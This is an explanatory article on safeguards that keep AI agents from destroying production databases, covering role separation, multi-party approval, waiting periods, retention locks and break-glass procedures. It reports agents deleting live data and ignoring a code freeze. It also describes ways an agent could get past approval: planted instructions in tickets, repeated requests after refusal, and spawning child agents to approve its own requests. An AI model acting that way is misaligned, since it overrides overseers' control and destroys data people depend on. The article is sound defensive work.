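Separate database roles would very likely have prevented this loss. If the agent's role had not owned the tables or their schema, PostgreSQL would have blocked it from dropping them, whatever address the agent gave to Prisma. In most of the earlier cases, splitting the credentials would have helped only with an added safeguard, but here PostgreSQL's ownership rule is the safeguard and is always on. The developer did want the agent to repair the schema, though, so the agent would have needed a copy to work on.

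### A safer order of work

An agent can do nearly all the work of a migration without a strong role in production.

1. The agent writes the migration and tries it on a development database that it owns.
2. A pipeline applies the migration to a recent copy of production and reports any errors.
3. An engineer reads the migration and the report, and approves it.
4. The pipeline takes a backup and applies the same file to production as `orders_migrator`.

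Testing on a copy of the production database matters because a migration that works on ten invented orders can fail on two million real ones. The copy contains customers' details, so it needs some care. A full copy of a PostgreSQL server also includes its roles and their passwords, so an agent that gets the migrator's password for the copy may also have the one for production. Someone should change the passwords on the copy before the agent can use it.

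In July 2026 Prisma announced a service that would carry out the second and fourth steps for databases it hosts, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs a login that can alter production. The agent would use a token to request migrations. It could no longer alter the database directly, but if the service ran every migration requested with the token, the agent could still drop a table by requesting a migration that does so. The approval in the third step adds a second party who can refuse the request.

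Engineers can easily miss one harmful line in a long migration, so it helps to have a tool flag it. Prisma 8 labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, and a pipeline can reject any migration that contains a destructive one. Tianzhou, whose company Bytebase sells a product that checks database commands, recommends rejecting `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and any `DELETE` that has no `WHERE` clause to limit which rows it removes. This rule catches the typical accident but not `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0`, which removes every order with a positive ID.

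Prisma 8 also records each database's schema version in that database and rejects migrations written for a different version. Madden says that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but it does so only if the two databases have different versions. Test and production databases often have the same version, and then the check won't stop a migration meant for one from running on the other.

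Destructive steps should wait for a later release. Suppose the agent is replacing the column `address` with `delivery_address`. The first migration adds the new column and copies the data across, and the application starts using it. The old column stays for a few weeks, so the original addresses can be recovered if the agent copied them wrongly, as with soft delete. A second migration, approved separately, then removes the old column.

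PostgreSQL can't enforce this order through permissions, because a role that can add a column to a table can also remove one. The pipeline's check and the engineer have to enforce it.

### What stays exposed

The agent can still make wrong changes to the rows it is allowed to change. With the `UPDATE` privilege, it can mark every order as cancelled or set every price to zero, and the database will run these updates like any others. PostgreSQL can limit the privilege to particular columns, whereas AWS's permissions can't limit changes to particular settings of an RDS database.

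```sql
REVOKE UPDATE ON shop.orders FROM orders_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status, delivery_note) ON shop.orders TO orders_agent;
```

Now the agent can't touch prices or addresses, but it can still cancel every order.

*Point-in-time recovery* can undo most of the damage the agent can still do. The database service keeps regular backups and a log of every change since, so it can rebuild the data as it was at a chosen moment. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels 3,000 orders at 14:05 and someone notices at 16:30. An engineer restores the database as it was at 14:04. On RDS this creates a second database next to the live one, so the shop keeps the orders that arrived in the meantime. The engineer then copies the old status of the 3,000 orders back into the live table, except for any that staff have already corrected by hand.

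To do this, the engineer has to know which rows the agent changed and when. A separate login for the agent makes this easier to find out, if the company logs the commands each role runs. Tianzhou advises relying on such a log instead of the agent's description of what it did. He also advises checking that recovery works before giving an agent access, because the agent may be wrong about whether it works, as Replit's was.

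Recovery also has a time limit, because RDS keeps automated backups for at most 35 days, and often for much less. An error that nobody notices until the next quarterly accounts may be permanent unless the company has older copies elsewhere. A restore also cannot undo effects outside the database, such as 3,000 emails telling customers that their orders were cancelled.

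## Choosing who or what approves the removal of a safeguard

So far, an engineer has held the removal credential for the orders database. The company could also leave the decision to whoever is running the agent, hand it to another agent, replace it with a waiting period, or make removal impossible until a set date.

| Who or what decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person running the agent | Answers quickly and knows the task | Often shares the agent's mistaken belief |
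| A second person | May notice what the others missed | Has to be available and pay attention |
| A second agent | Is available at any hour | The same error or planted text can affect both agents |
| A fixed waiting period | Needs nobody's approval | Fails if nobody notices in time |
| Nobody until a set date | Nobody can trick a person into agreeing | Nobody can correct a mistake |

A second person seems the best choice to approve removing a safeguard on production data when nobody could undo the deletion. A waiting period is enough for most other deletions, if the company sets it up properly. A second agent can help by refusing bad requests, but it shouldn't have the power to approve any.

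### The person running the agent

The person running the agent is usually at the keyboard already, so asking them takes little time. They can stop an agent that ignores its instructions, as Replit's agent ignored Jason Lemkin's code freeze.

Human approvers are much less likely to stop a mistake they share with the agent. Someone who has worked with an agent for an hour has been reading its explanations and may have picked up the same wrong idea of which database is which. Alexey Grigorev agreed to the command that destroyed his course platform because he too thought it would delete only duplicates.

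The removal credential tends to end up on the same computer as the agent, where the agent can find it. A developer with nobody else to approve the removal can keep the credential on another device and add a waiting period, so they can reconsider the next day.

### A second person

The best-known two-person rule is for nuclear weapons, which Saltzer and Schroeder used as an example in 1975. The US Air Force calls it the Two-Person Concept, and its purpose is to keep anyone who is alone with a weapon from mishandling it, by mistake or on purpose (The President and the Bomb, *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*). In American missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both (The President and the Bomb, *Two-man rule*).

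The 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction requires two people who both know the safety requirements of the task and can promptly detect an incorrect act. It also counts it as a violation if someone alone in a restricted area had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they did nothing. The same standard makes sense for agents. If an agent could have removed a safeguard alone, the separation failed, even if the agent left the safeguard in place.

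The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule for its computers after Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator, leaked its documents in 2013. In an interview that June, quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013), the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said a second check would apply to each of its 1,000 system administrators. He later said that server rooms were now locked and only teams of two could enter, but that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*.

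Three years later, in August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the NSA had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them. The agency also lacked guidance on managing the keys. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) adds that the NSA had failed to reduce its number of privileged users. A company that announces a two-person rule for its agents could easily have the same trouble, because the rule depends on details such as who has a copy of which key.

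Under the control NIST calls dual authorisation, AC-3(2), an organisation chooses certain privileged commands and requires two authorised people to approve each one. The guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. It also advises weighing the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. Emergencies therefore need a separate route. NIST has another dual-authorisation control, CP-9(7), for deleting or destroying backups.

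A company that has to meet AC-3(2) needs two engineers. For other companies, one engineer besides the agent may be enough, if that engineer can judge the request. Under a related control on system changes, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people should be able to tell whether a change correctly implements what was approved. For the orders database, that means someone who knows which databases are live, so a manager who would have to ask the agent is a poor choice.

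### AWS's approval for backup vaults, step by step

AWS sells backup storage called a logically air-gapped vault, and a company can require a team's approval before anyone gains access to it from another account. If an intruder takes over the company's main account while its order backups are in such a vault, the engineers need to restore the orders from an account the intruder doesn't control.

1. Long before the emergency, an administrator creates a second AWS organisation for recovery and forms an approval team there. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes how to share the team with the account that owns the vault and with a recovery account. A team needs at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two approvals, according to AWS.
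2. An engineer in the recovery account asks to create a *restore access vault*, an entry point to the backups that stores no data itself. AWS checks the engineer's own permissions and then suspends the request.
3. AWS emails the approvers. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, they can see who is asking, which operation, when, from which account and region, and any comment from the requester.
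4. Each approver votes and confirms the vote with a six-digit code from another email.
5. Once enough approvers have agreed, AWS carries out the operation automatically with the engineer's permissions, provided that the engineer still has them. After 24 hours the request expires, and AWS counts silence as a rejection.

Without the code, an administrator of the company's login system could reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name, as AWS (2026) explained when it introduced the code in February. In May, AWS (2026) announced the same requirement for votes on these vaults. The company still has to keep the approvers' mailboxes out of the agent's reach, which takes some care now that many people let agents read their email.

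AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* says the current team must also approve any change to its members or threshold, and any request to detach it from the vault. An administrator who dislikes the rule therefore can't remove it alone. But if too many approvers leave the company or stop reading the emails, nobody can approve anything, including a new team. Administrators can now run test approvals to find out who still responds, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

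AWS Multi-party approval doesn't help with deletion protection. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations the product covers: opening and revoking restore access, attaching and detaching teams, and importing certain encryption keys for payments. The list doesn't include turning off deletion protection on a database or deleting a backup vault.

For the orders database, the company has to build its own approval step. AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, can pause a procedure and issue a token that resumes it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes an approval application that receives the token, shows the request to a reviewer, and resumes or cancels the procedure based on the answer. The agent must have no access to this application, because the application holds the credential for resuming the procedure.

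### Azure and Google

Azure's equivalent protects more of the settings that an agent might weaken. A company attaches a *Resource Guard* to its backup vaults, and a security administrator owns the guard. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* says that disabling soft delete and removing the guard's protection always require permission on the guard. The company can also require this permission for other operations, such as deleting backups, shortening retention and disabling immutability.

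The approval works differently from AWS's. The backup administrator asks for access, and the security administrator grants the temporary Backup MUA Operator role. While the role lasts, its holder can perform any guarded operation, so someone who asked to shorten one retention period could also turn off soft delete. The security administrator must revoke the role afterward or use a tool that ends it automatically. Granting the broader Contributor role by mistake would let the recipient delete the guard.

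Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* describes a similar approach to project liens, using a role that can only modify liens. An approver sees who wants the role, for how long and why, and the role expires automatically, after an hour in the example. Google recommends setting this up for a whole folder of projects, which presumably lets the requester remove the lien from every project in the folder during that hour, even if the written reason mentions only one. Anyone with the legacy Owner role can skip the process.

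In Google Workspace, Google's suite of office software, each approval covers a single change. According to Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, the approver sees the current setting next to the proposed one, and Google makes the change if the approver agrees. The feature covers settings in the Workspace administration console but not cloud databases. Changes made through an API have separate switches, which a company also has to turn on.

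| Product | What an approval gives the requester | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval | One operation, which AWS carries out | The request expires after 24 hours |
| Azure Resource Guard | A role covering every guarded operation | When someone or a tool revokes the role |
| Google Cloud, for liens | A role that can remove liens | Automatically, after the approved time |
| Google Workspace | One change, which Google carries out | The request expires after three days |

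When an approver grants an agent a role that can remove a safeguard, the agent's acting credential can also remove that safeguard until the role expires, and an agent can make hundreds of calls in an hour. On Azure and Google Cloud, an engineer, not the agent, should therefore request the role and make the change.

### What makes an approval worth having

The approver has to be independent, so neither the agent nor the person running it can supply the approval. The approver also has to see the exact change, because an engineer can't check a request like "The agent needs to clean up some databases." A useful request names the database, its account, the proposed change, and what the company would lose if the request were wrong. AWS also recommends including the agent's reasoning and the data it relied on.

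Some of the information shown to the approver should come from a source other than the agent. If the agent mistakenly believes that the `orders` database is a test copy, it will say so fluently and give reasons. The approval application can check directly when the database last handled a query, how large it is and whether a recent backup exists. An engineer who sees "last query: 4 seconds ago" next to "unused test copy" has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

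The approval should cover the whole operation. If an engineer approves only turning off deletion protection, the agent may delete the database immediately or leave it unprotected for months. The engineer should instead approve one fixed procedure that turns off protection, takes a final snapshot and deletes the named database. The company can run this procedure as a runbook with its own role, like the one for resizing described earlier, so the agent never holds the permission to turn off protection.

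The version of a file that runs also has to be the version the approver read. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon for running agents that enforces this. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but only a person can approve it for use. The system stores the approval as a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. If the agent changes a single character afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.

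An approval should also expire and work only once. Suppose an engineer approves deleting `orders-test`, and the agent deletes it. A month later, a colleague creates an important database with the same name. If the old approval still works, the agent can delete the new database too. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice.

AWS allows standing approvals, where a reviewer agrees once to a narrow kind of operation and later requests of that kind proceed without another review. It advises excluding riskier operations from these approvals or asking the reviewer again at set intervals. Removing a safeguard from production data should be excluded, because it happens so rarely that a standing approval would save little effort.

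### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of bad requests. If a second reviewer also misses 20%, and the two make their mistakes independently, an average of 4% of bad requests get past both. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, 20% still get through.

Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. If the second reviewer follows the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, then of the two remaining bad requests, one goes through because the second reviewer follows, and 0.2 go through by an independent mistake. That makes 1.2. In general, for *n* bad requests, a miss rate of *m* and a probability *c* that the second reviewer follows the first, the expected number is

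*n* × *m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*).

The 20% is only an example, but the formula shows which improvements help most. With *c* at one half, reviewers who miss only 10% would let through 0.55 of the ten. Fully independent reviewers who still miss 20% would let through slightly fewer, 0.4. Independence is easy to improve, because the approval page can hide the first reviewer's vote until the second has voted.

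A team with more members than required approvals is weaker than it looks. If any two of three members can approve a request, a member who spots a problem can't block the request when the other two miss the problem.

| Approvals needed | Bad requests let through, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 of 3 | 1.04 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.58 |

These figures assume that each reviewer independently misses 20% of bad requests. The smallest team AWS allows, two of three, lets through more than twice as many bad requests as a strict pair, but it can still act when one member is on holiday. A member who rejects a request should tell the others why straight away, because AWS carries out the operation as soon as the threshold is met.

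An agent can also ask again after a refusal. If a single reviewer judges each attempt independently and has a 20% chance of approving a bad request each time, three attempts per request will get an average of 4.9 of the ten bad requests approved. The approver should see earlier refusals of the same request, and the approval application should reject repeats unless something in the request has changed.

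### Whether a second agent counts

Suppose the company gives the removal credential to a second agent, whose only job is to review requests from the first. If the first agent can't obtain that credential, neither agent can delete the database alone. This arrangement seems to pass the test set out at the start, but only if the second agent makes its own decisions, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

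If both agents run on the same model, a database name or a misleading configuration file that fools the first may well fool the second, so *c* in the formula could be high. Using a model from another developer for one of them may lower *c*, but a company shouldn't assume so without testing both agents on the same set of bad requests.

Both agents may also read the same material. If someone plants instructions in a support ticket, the first agent may follow them and quote the ticket in its request, exposing the second agent to the same instructions. AWS says that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request must not decide how risky the request is. It recommends fixed rules for that decision, with a model's assessment as an optional addition that the rules check.

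Letting two agents approve each other's requests is worse still, because one planted document that reaches both is enough to get a safeguard removed. Even without an attacker, agents that share a goal, such as finishing a migration tonight, have little reason to refuse each other.

L3M rules out such pairs. An agent may grant authority to agents it has created, called its children, but never to itself. A child's authority can't exceed its parent's when the parent creates it, and a person gives the top agent its authority. Two agents can't be each other's parent, so they can't trade permissions. If the person leaves out the permission to remove a safeguard, no agent further down can receive it from a parent. Eisenach and colleagues proved these limits with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover the records that agents can write, but not an agent with unrestricted access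 to the computer.

A company shouldn't rely on the rule if it gives the removal permission to a top-level agent. That agent could create a child agent, give it the permission and ask it to approve the parent's request. The child would technically be a separate agent, but the parent would have chosen its instructions and everything it knows. When working out sufficient sets, a company should count an agent and everything it can create as one party.

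L3M uses a second model as a reviewer. When an agent requests an action that the system can neither undo nor confine, a model without tools classifies the request as safe or unsafe. If the verdict is unsafe, the agent can drop the request, choose a safer method, or argue its case. If the agent and the reviewer still disagree, the system asks a person. If the reviewer is unreachable or gives no clear verdict, the system treats the request as unsafe. Eisenach and colleagues call this review "defence in depth, not a boundary" and rely on limited permissions for the actual protection. A request that the reviewer classifies as safe can run without a person seeing it, so this review alone wouldn't be enough for removing a safeguard.

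The company can avoid that weakness by letting the reviewing agent refuse requests but not approve them, and sending the rest to an engineer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a similar automated first pass, so that people see only the cases that need judgement. The engineer shouldn't take the lack of a refusal as a sign that a request is safe, or they will start to defer to the agent's review.

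A fixed rule may work even better. The approval application could refuse to unprotect any database that has handled a query in the past week. That rule would have stopped the agent in the orders story, and planted text cannot create an exception to it. It would also block some legitimate requests, such as one to delete a database that a forgotten monitoring tool still queries, and an engineer would have to handle those.

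### When a waiting period can replace the approver

Soft delete suits agents that delete many things of little value, because engineers don't have to review fifty requests a day to delete test databases. Whether it protects anything important depends on two conditions.

Someone must find out about the deletion before the waiting period ends. People notice within minutes when a live database disappears, because the shop stops working, but when an agent deletes a backup, nothing visible happens and the period can pass without anyone knowing. The system therefore has to send a message to a person who can recognise a mistake and knows how to undo it. A message to the agent or to a mailbox that nobody reads isn't enough. The period also has to be longer than people's absences, since 48 hours starting on a Friday evening will end before anyone is back at work.

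The acting credential must also be unable to end the waiting period early. If the agent can purge what it has deleted or shorten the waiting period, it can effectively switch off soft delete. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* warns that someone with a backup administrator's credentials can shorten the soft-delete period on an Azure backup vault unless the company has made soft delete always-on. A Resource Guard requires a second administrator to approve that change.

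When Railway announced its 48-hour wait for deletions through the API, it didn't say whether it notifies anyone, or whether the token that deleted a volume can also cut the wait short. A customer who relies on the wait should test both with a disposable volume.

RDS has no such waiting period for databases, but the company could build one. A small service would hold the permission to delete, accept requests from the agent, post each one in the engineers' chat and carry it out after seven days unless someone objects. The database would keep running in the meantime, so a mistaken request wouldn't cause an outage, but the engineers could catch the mistake only from the chat message. To address this, the service could block connections to the database on the sixth day. If anything still needs the database, people will complain while the data is intact.

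Even a good waiting period can't replace an approver when the harm is immediate. If a hospital's appointment system goes down for an hour, patients miss treatment even if someone restores the data later. A waiting period doesn't protect secrecy either, because once a private file is made public and a stranger copies it, nobody can reverse the disclosure.

### Nobody until a set date

A retention lock in its strictest form needs no approver. The company decides once, when it sets the lock, and until the lock expires, neither a tired engineer nor a persuasive agent can get it removed. Of the five choices, only this one still works if someone steals every credential the company has except those needed to close the account.

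A strict lock works only for data that nobody should need to change, such as backups. The live orders database has to accept new orders, and someone will eventually have to replace it. A strict lock can also conflict with a customer's legal right to have personal data deleted, so the company should get legal advice before locking anything for years. Locking one copy of the orders for a few weeks, as suggested earlier, avoids most of that difficulty. The company still needs someone to approve the removal of every other safeguard.

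## Writing the break-glass procedure

The engineer who holds the removal credential for the orders database may be on a plane when someone needs it, or the company's login system may be down, so nobody can approve anything. A company with no break-glass procedure will have to improvise, and the quickest fix is to give a colleague, or the agent, a permanent administrator key.

Approval rules can also lock everyone out, even without an outage. Microsoft describes this problem in Entra, its service for managing logins. A company can require its administrators to get approval each time they need their powers. If it names no approvers, requests go by default to administrators whose powers are already active. When every administrator needs approval first, none are active, and nobody can approve the first request.

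### Emergency access that failed with everything else

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity on Facebook's internal network disconnected all of its data centres. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook (2021) explains that its DNS servers, which translate web names into addresses, withdraw from the internet automatically when they lose contact with the data centres. They did so, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages.

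Facebook's backup way in, a separate "out-of-band" network, was also down, so the company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security and tamper-resistant routers slowed them. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. Facebook argued in its engineering post that better day-to-day security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a good defence of the security measures at the data centres, but it doesn't explain why the backup network failed along with the main one.

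Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had similar trouble twice in late 2025. *Code Orange* (2025) reports that both outages lasted longer because security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. The company secures its own systems with its own products, so when its network fails, staff can also lose the tools to repair it. Some customers were also locked out of their control panel because its login page relied on a Cloudflare bot check that had stopped working. By the following spring, Cloudflare had built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services and tested them in a drill with more than 200 staff.

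An emergency route may not cover every failure. AWS documents a way to sign in when IAM Identity Center, its own login service, is down, but notes that this works only while the customer's external identity provider is running.

The company that runs the orders database should therefore list everything its engineer would use during an emergency, from the phone that receives the alarm to the password manager, the VPN and the approval application from the previous section. If the approval application stores its requests in the orders database, it will fail when the database does.

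### Three published designs

For emergencies, Microsoft recommends spare administrator accounts that nobody uses otherwise, and AWS recommends a role that a few people can take on. AWS gives details in several documents, including *Break glass access*, *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process*, and *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, a worked example for Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software in containers).

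Google's design starts from a rule called Zero Touch Prod. Every change to a live system must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by an engineer through an audited break-glass route. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, gives guidelines for that route.

| | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
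| Who may use it | Authorised administrators, with at least two accounts | A few named people, with at least two users | Usually only the team that keeps the service running |
| What protects it | Security keys in fireproof safes at separate sites | One person has the password, another the hardware key | For network access, rooms with extra physical security |
| Who hears about it | Other administrators, at every sign-in | The on-call team | Whoever monitors break-glass use |
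| When it expires | Never, as the account is always active | After an hour in the worked example | Temporary access where it is useful |
| Review | After every use | After every use, with a written record | For example, in a weekly team meeting |
| Rehearsal | At least every 90 days | Quarterly in the worked example | Regularly |

In the same book, Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) explains that staff set criteria for which outages were in scope, applied them to a sample of the reports written after outages, and extrapolated to the rest. The 2019 slides give the figure as a share of outages "in scope", so the share of all Google's outages may be smaller. The estimate is also a judgement Google made in hindsight about a system it built.

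The estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how many outages emergency access prevented. Emergency access probably helped mainly by making the rest of the rule tolerable. Google says engineers may resist losing direct access to live systems, and that it reduces this friction by making sure they can still get in during an emergency.

### Who may invoke it, and for what

Czapiński and Wolafka give a simple argument for keeping the group small. If each engineer with dangerous access has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for *n* engineers. That is about 1.4% for a team of 14 but over 75% for 1,400. The 0.1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of people.

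The group can also be too small. Before its repairs, Cloudflare gave only a handful of people emergency access, and only to some of the tools, which was not enough during a large outage. For the orders database, the on-call engineer and a deputy should be enough, with a manager to call if neither answers. AWS advises escalating requests through the management chain until someone approves them, and making sure this works outside business hours.

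AWS's arrangement gives one person the password and another the hardware key, so two people usually have to take part. This is safer, but both must be awake. One engineer is probably enough here if the company keeps copies of its orders in a second account, as recommended earlier, and nobody can use this emergency role to reach them. Without such copies, the company should require two people.

The procedure also has to define an emergency. AWS recommends listing the failures that count and how to confirm each one. It also recommends a separate process for each failure, because people tend to overuse a general one. For the orders database, an emergency could mean that customers can't place orders, the engineer has confirmed this herself, and no existing playbook fixes it.

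### Where the credential is and how to activate it

Microsoft mainly recommends shared emergency accounts with keys kept in safes, but it also allows individual emergency accounts, which work remotely and show who used them. Individual accounts, each with its own hardware key, are better for a small company with engineers on call at home, who can't quickly get to an office safe at night. Each emergency account must use a different login method from the engineer's ordinary account, because otherwise one failure could disable both.

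The company should create the role in advance because, as AWS points out, the services for creating roles may be unavailable during an emergency. The rules for taking on a role called `orders-break-glass` could look like this, adapted from AWS's Kubernetes example.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["sts:SetSourceIdentity", "sts:AssumeRole"],
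      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:root"},
      "Condition": {
        "Null": {"sts:SourceIdentity": "false"},
        "NumericLessThan": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthAge": "900"},
        "Bool": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent": "true"}
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The principal is a separate AWS account for operations, whose administrators decide which engineers may ask for the role. The conditions require the engineer to have signed in with a second factor, such as a code from a device, within the last 15 minutes. She must also name the session, and that name appears in every log entry. AWS's example requires the name to match her own username, because otherwise she could enter a colleague's. Requiring a name prevents anyone from switching to the role in AWS's web console, so the engineer needs to be comfortable with the command line.

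AWS gives its Kubernetes role full powers over the cluster, because the fault might be anywhere. The role for the orders database can be much narrower, with permission to modify only that database and its restored copies. The company may need a broader emergency role for other failures, but nobody should have to use it to change one database.

In AWS's example, the engineer's temporary keys end up in her terminal, so she should activate the role on a machine where no agent runs. Microsoft has a similar rule that limits the use of emergency accounts to a designated secure workstation.

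### Alerts, expiry and what expiry leaves behind

The alert should go straight to people who can act on it. AWS recommends notifying the on-call rotation rather than a ticket queue, and warns that an alert rule set up in the wrong region never fires. Someone other than the engineer who activated the role should also receive the alert, so they can ask what is going on. Any use of the role that doesn't match a recorded incident needs investigation.

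An AWS role session can be as short as 15 minutes, and the role's owner can set a maximum of between one and twelve hours. Half an hour is a reasonable starting point for the orders database, since the engineer can activate the role again if she needs longer.

When the session expires, the engineer loses her access, but any safeguard she turned off stays off. The procedure therefore needs a last step in which she turns deletion protection back on and someone else checks that she did. If she forgets, the compliance rule mentioned earlier can flag the unprotected database.

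### Review and rehearsal

AWS lists what to record before closing an incident, including what failed, who took on the role and on whose authority, every action they took, and when normal access returned. Barrett and colleagues suggest that teams review the past week's emergency access in their regular meetings. Teammates know the work, so they are well placed to notice a colleague repeatedly opening something he doesn't need.

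Reviewers should also look for missing tools. According to Barrett and colleagues, a task that requires emergency access often needs a safer everyday method. If the engineer uses the role twice for the same task, someone should write a playbook for it.

A rehearsal has to show that the right person can get in and that others can't. In AWS's example, the engineer takes on the role normally, then tries without a second factor, then with a sign-in that is too old. The last two attempts must fail. A payments technology company ran the test with and without a second factor in more than 50 AWS accounts before a large migration, which it completed without locking anyone out. AWS doesn't report that the company ever needed the emergency route, so this is better evidence that such testing is practical across many accounts than that it prevented a lockout.

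Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that skips this may find during a crisis that the credentials have expired, someone has disabled the accounts, or the alerts don't work. Microsoft also recommends changing the combination of any safe when someone who knows it leaves.

### What happened when hospitals made it easy

Hospitals often let staff override the normal limits on who may read a patient's record, because the information they need doesn't always follow the expected pattern. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system in Norway that relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

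Frequent use also makes review much harder. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, simulated two scenarios in a fictional hospital system. It concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every time staff extended their own access, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. The thesis also suggests that allocating access differently would save health workers considerable time they now spend unblocking information they need for everyday work.

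This evidence is limited, since one study covers a single system twenty years ago and the other is a simulation. Hospitals also differ from databases, because a nurse may need an unexpected record several times in one shift, whereas hardly anyone needs to turn off deletion protection in a typical month. The company risks the same result mainly if its ordinary permissions are too tight. If the on-call engineer has to use the emergency role to resize a database, she will use it every week, and her colleagues will soon stop reading the alerts. AWS similarly says its Kubernetes role becomes "background noise" if someone uses it weekly.

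### Whether an agent may invoke it

The argument for letting an agent invoke the procedure is speed. At three in the morning, an agent can read the logs before an engineer is ready to start, and it may well diagnose the fault better than someone who has just woken up. If customers can't order, the shop loses money every minute it waits for a person.

The drawback of letting the agent declare an emergency is that its own reading of events decides what counts as one. Suppose orders are failing because the company that processes the shop's card payments has an outage. The agent notices the failures and finds that a clean-up job deleted thousands of rows from the orders database at 03:00. The job does this every night, but the agent concludes that it has destroyed something important, declares an emergency, and replaces a healthy database with an older copy. An agent could make this mistake in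 good faith. Someone who wanted the safeguard off could also plant a false alarm in a log or a support ticket.

The usual protections of a break-glass route don't help much against an agent. They work on people partly because people know a colleague will ask them the next morning about using it. The prospect of a review probably doesn't restrain an agent in the same way. Alarms and session limits may also be too slow, since the PocketOS deletion took only seconds.

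Letting the agent activate the role also fails the test set out at the start, however rarely the agent uses it.

A compromise is to let the monitoring system, not the agent, declare the emergency. The agent could then activate the role only if, say, orders had been failing for ten minutes. This would prevent an agent from inventing an outage, but it wouldn't help in the payment example, where the outage is real and the agent is wrong about its cause. The agent might also have caused the outage. If the company can foresee both the failure and the repair, it can give the agent a playbook instead.

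In its Kubernetes article, AWS advises against giving a break-glass role to automation, calling the result a "standing administrative credential with a misleading name". But it also suggests keeping a second administrator entry for each cluster, possibly held by the pipeline that creates the clusters. If an agent can edit that pipeline without review, it already has administrator access, and probably nobody will get an alert when the agent uses that access.

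Administrators disagree even about the milder idea of giving an application's identity emergency administrator rights. In *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, Merill polled people on LinkedIn and X about doing this in Entra as a backup to the usual accounts, and the 817 votes showed no clear consensus. The poll covered only which kind of identity should hold the rights, so it gives little support for or against letting a model decide when to use them.

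The agent should therefore be able to call for help and prepare everything, but a person should activate the access. If the company can't have anyone on call, it should give the agent more playbooks for reversible repairs and accept that some faults will wait until morning.

### An incident at 03:00

Suppose the clean-up job goes wrong one night and empties the table of delivery options, so customers can no longer place orders. The agent can restore copies of the database under a new name, but it can't modify the production database.

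The shop connects to a database called `orders`. To replace it with a restored copy, someone has to rename the damaged database and then give its old name to the copy. Renaming requires `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, the same permission that allows someone to turn off deletion protection, so it requires the emergency role even though nobody wants to remove a safeguard. In this example, restoring takes 25 minutes and each rename takes ten.

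| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The clean-up job empties the table and orders start to fail. |
| 03:02 | The monitoring system phones the on-call engineer and starts the agent. |
| 03:04 | The agent finds the deletion in the database log and pauses the clean-up job. |
| 03:06 | The agent starts restoring the database, as it was one second before the deletion, under the name `orders-restored`. |
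| 03:07 | The agent sends the engineer its diagnosis, the log entries and the two renaming commands. She is now at her laptop. |
| 03:09 | The engineer tries to place an order and gets an error. She checks that the payment company is working, and counts the rows in the table herself. |
| 03:14 | The engineer activates the role for 30 minutes on a machine where no agent runs. Her deputy gets an alert. She renames `orders` to `orders-broken`. |
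| 03:31 | The restored copy is ready. The agent compares its tables with the previous day's figures and reports that they look right. |
| 03:33 | The engineer renames `orders-restored` to `orders` and turns on its deletion protection in the same command. |
| 03:43 | The shop accepts orders again. |
| 03:44 | The emergency session expires. |

The engineer turns on protection for the restored copy at 03:33 because it is off by default. Nobody deletes the damaged database that night. It stays protected for a week in case it holds something the copy lacks, such as a change staff made just after 03:00. Emergencies rarely require a deletion, and a request for one at night should make the engineer suspicious.

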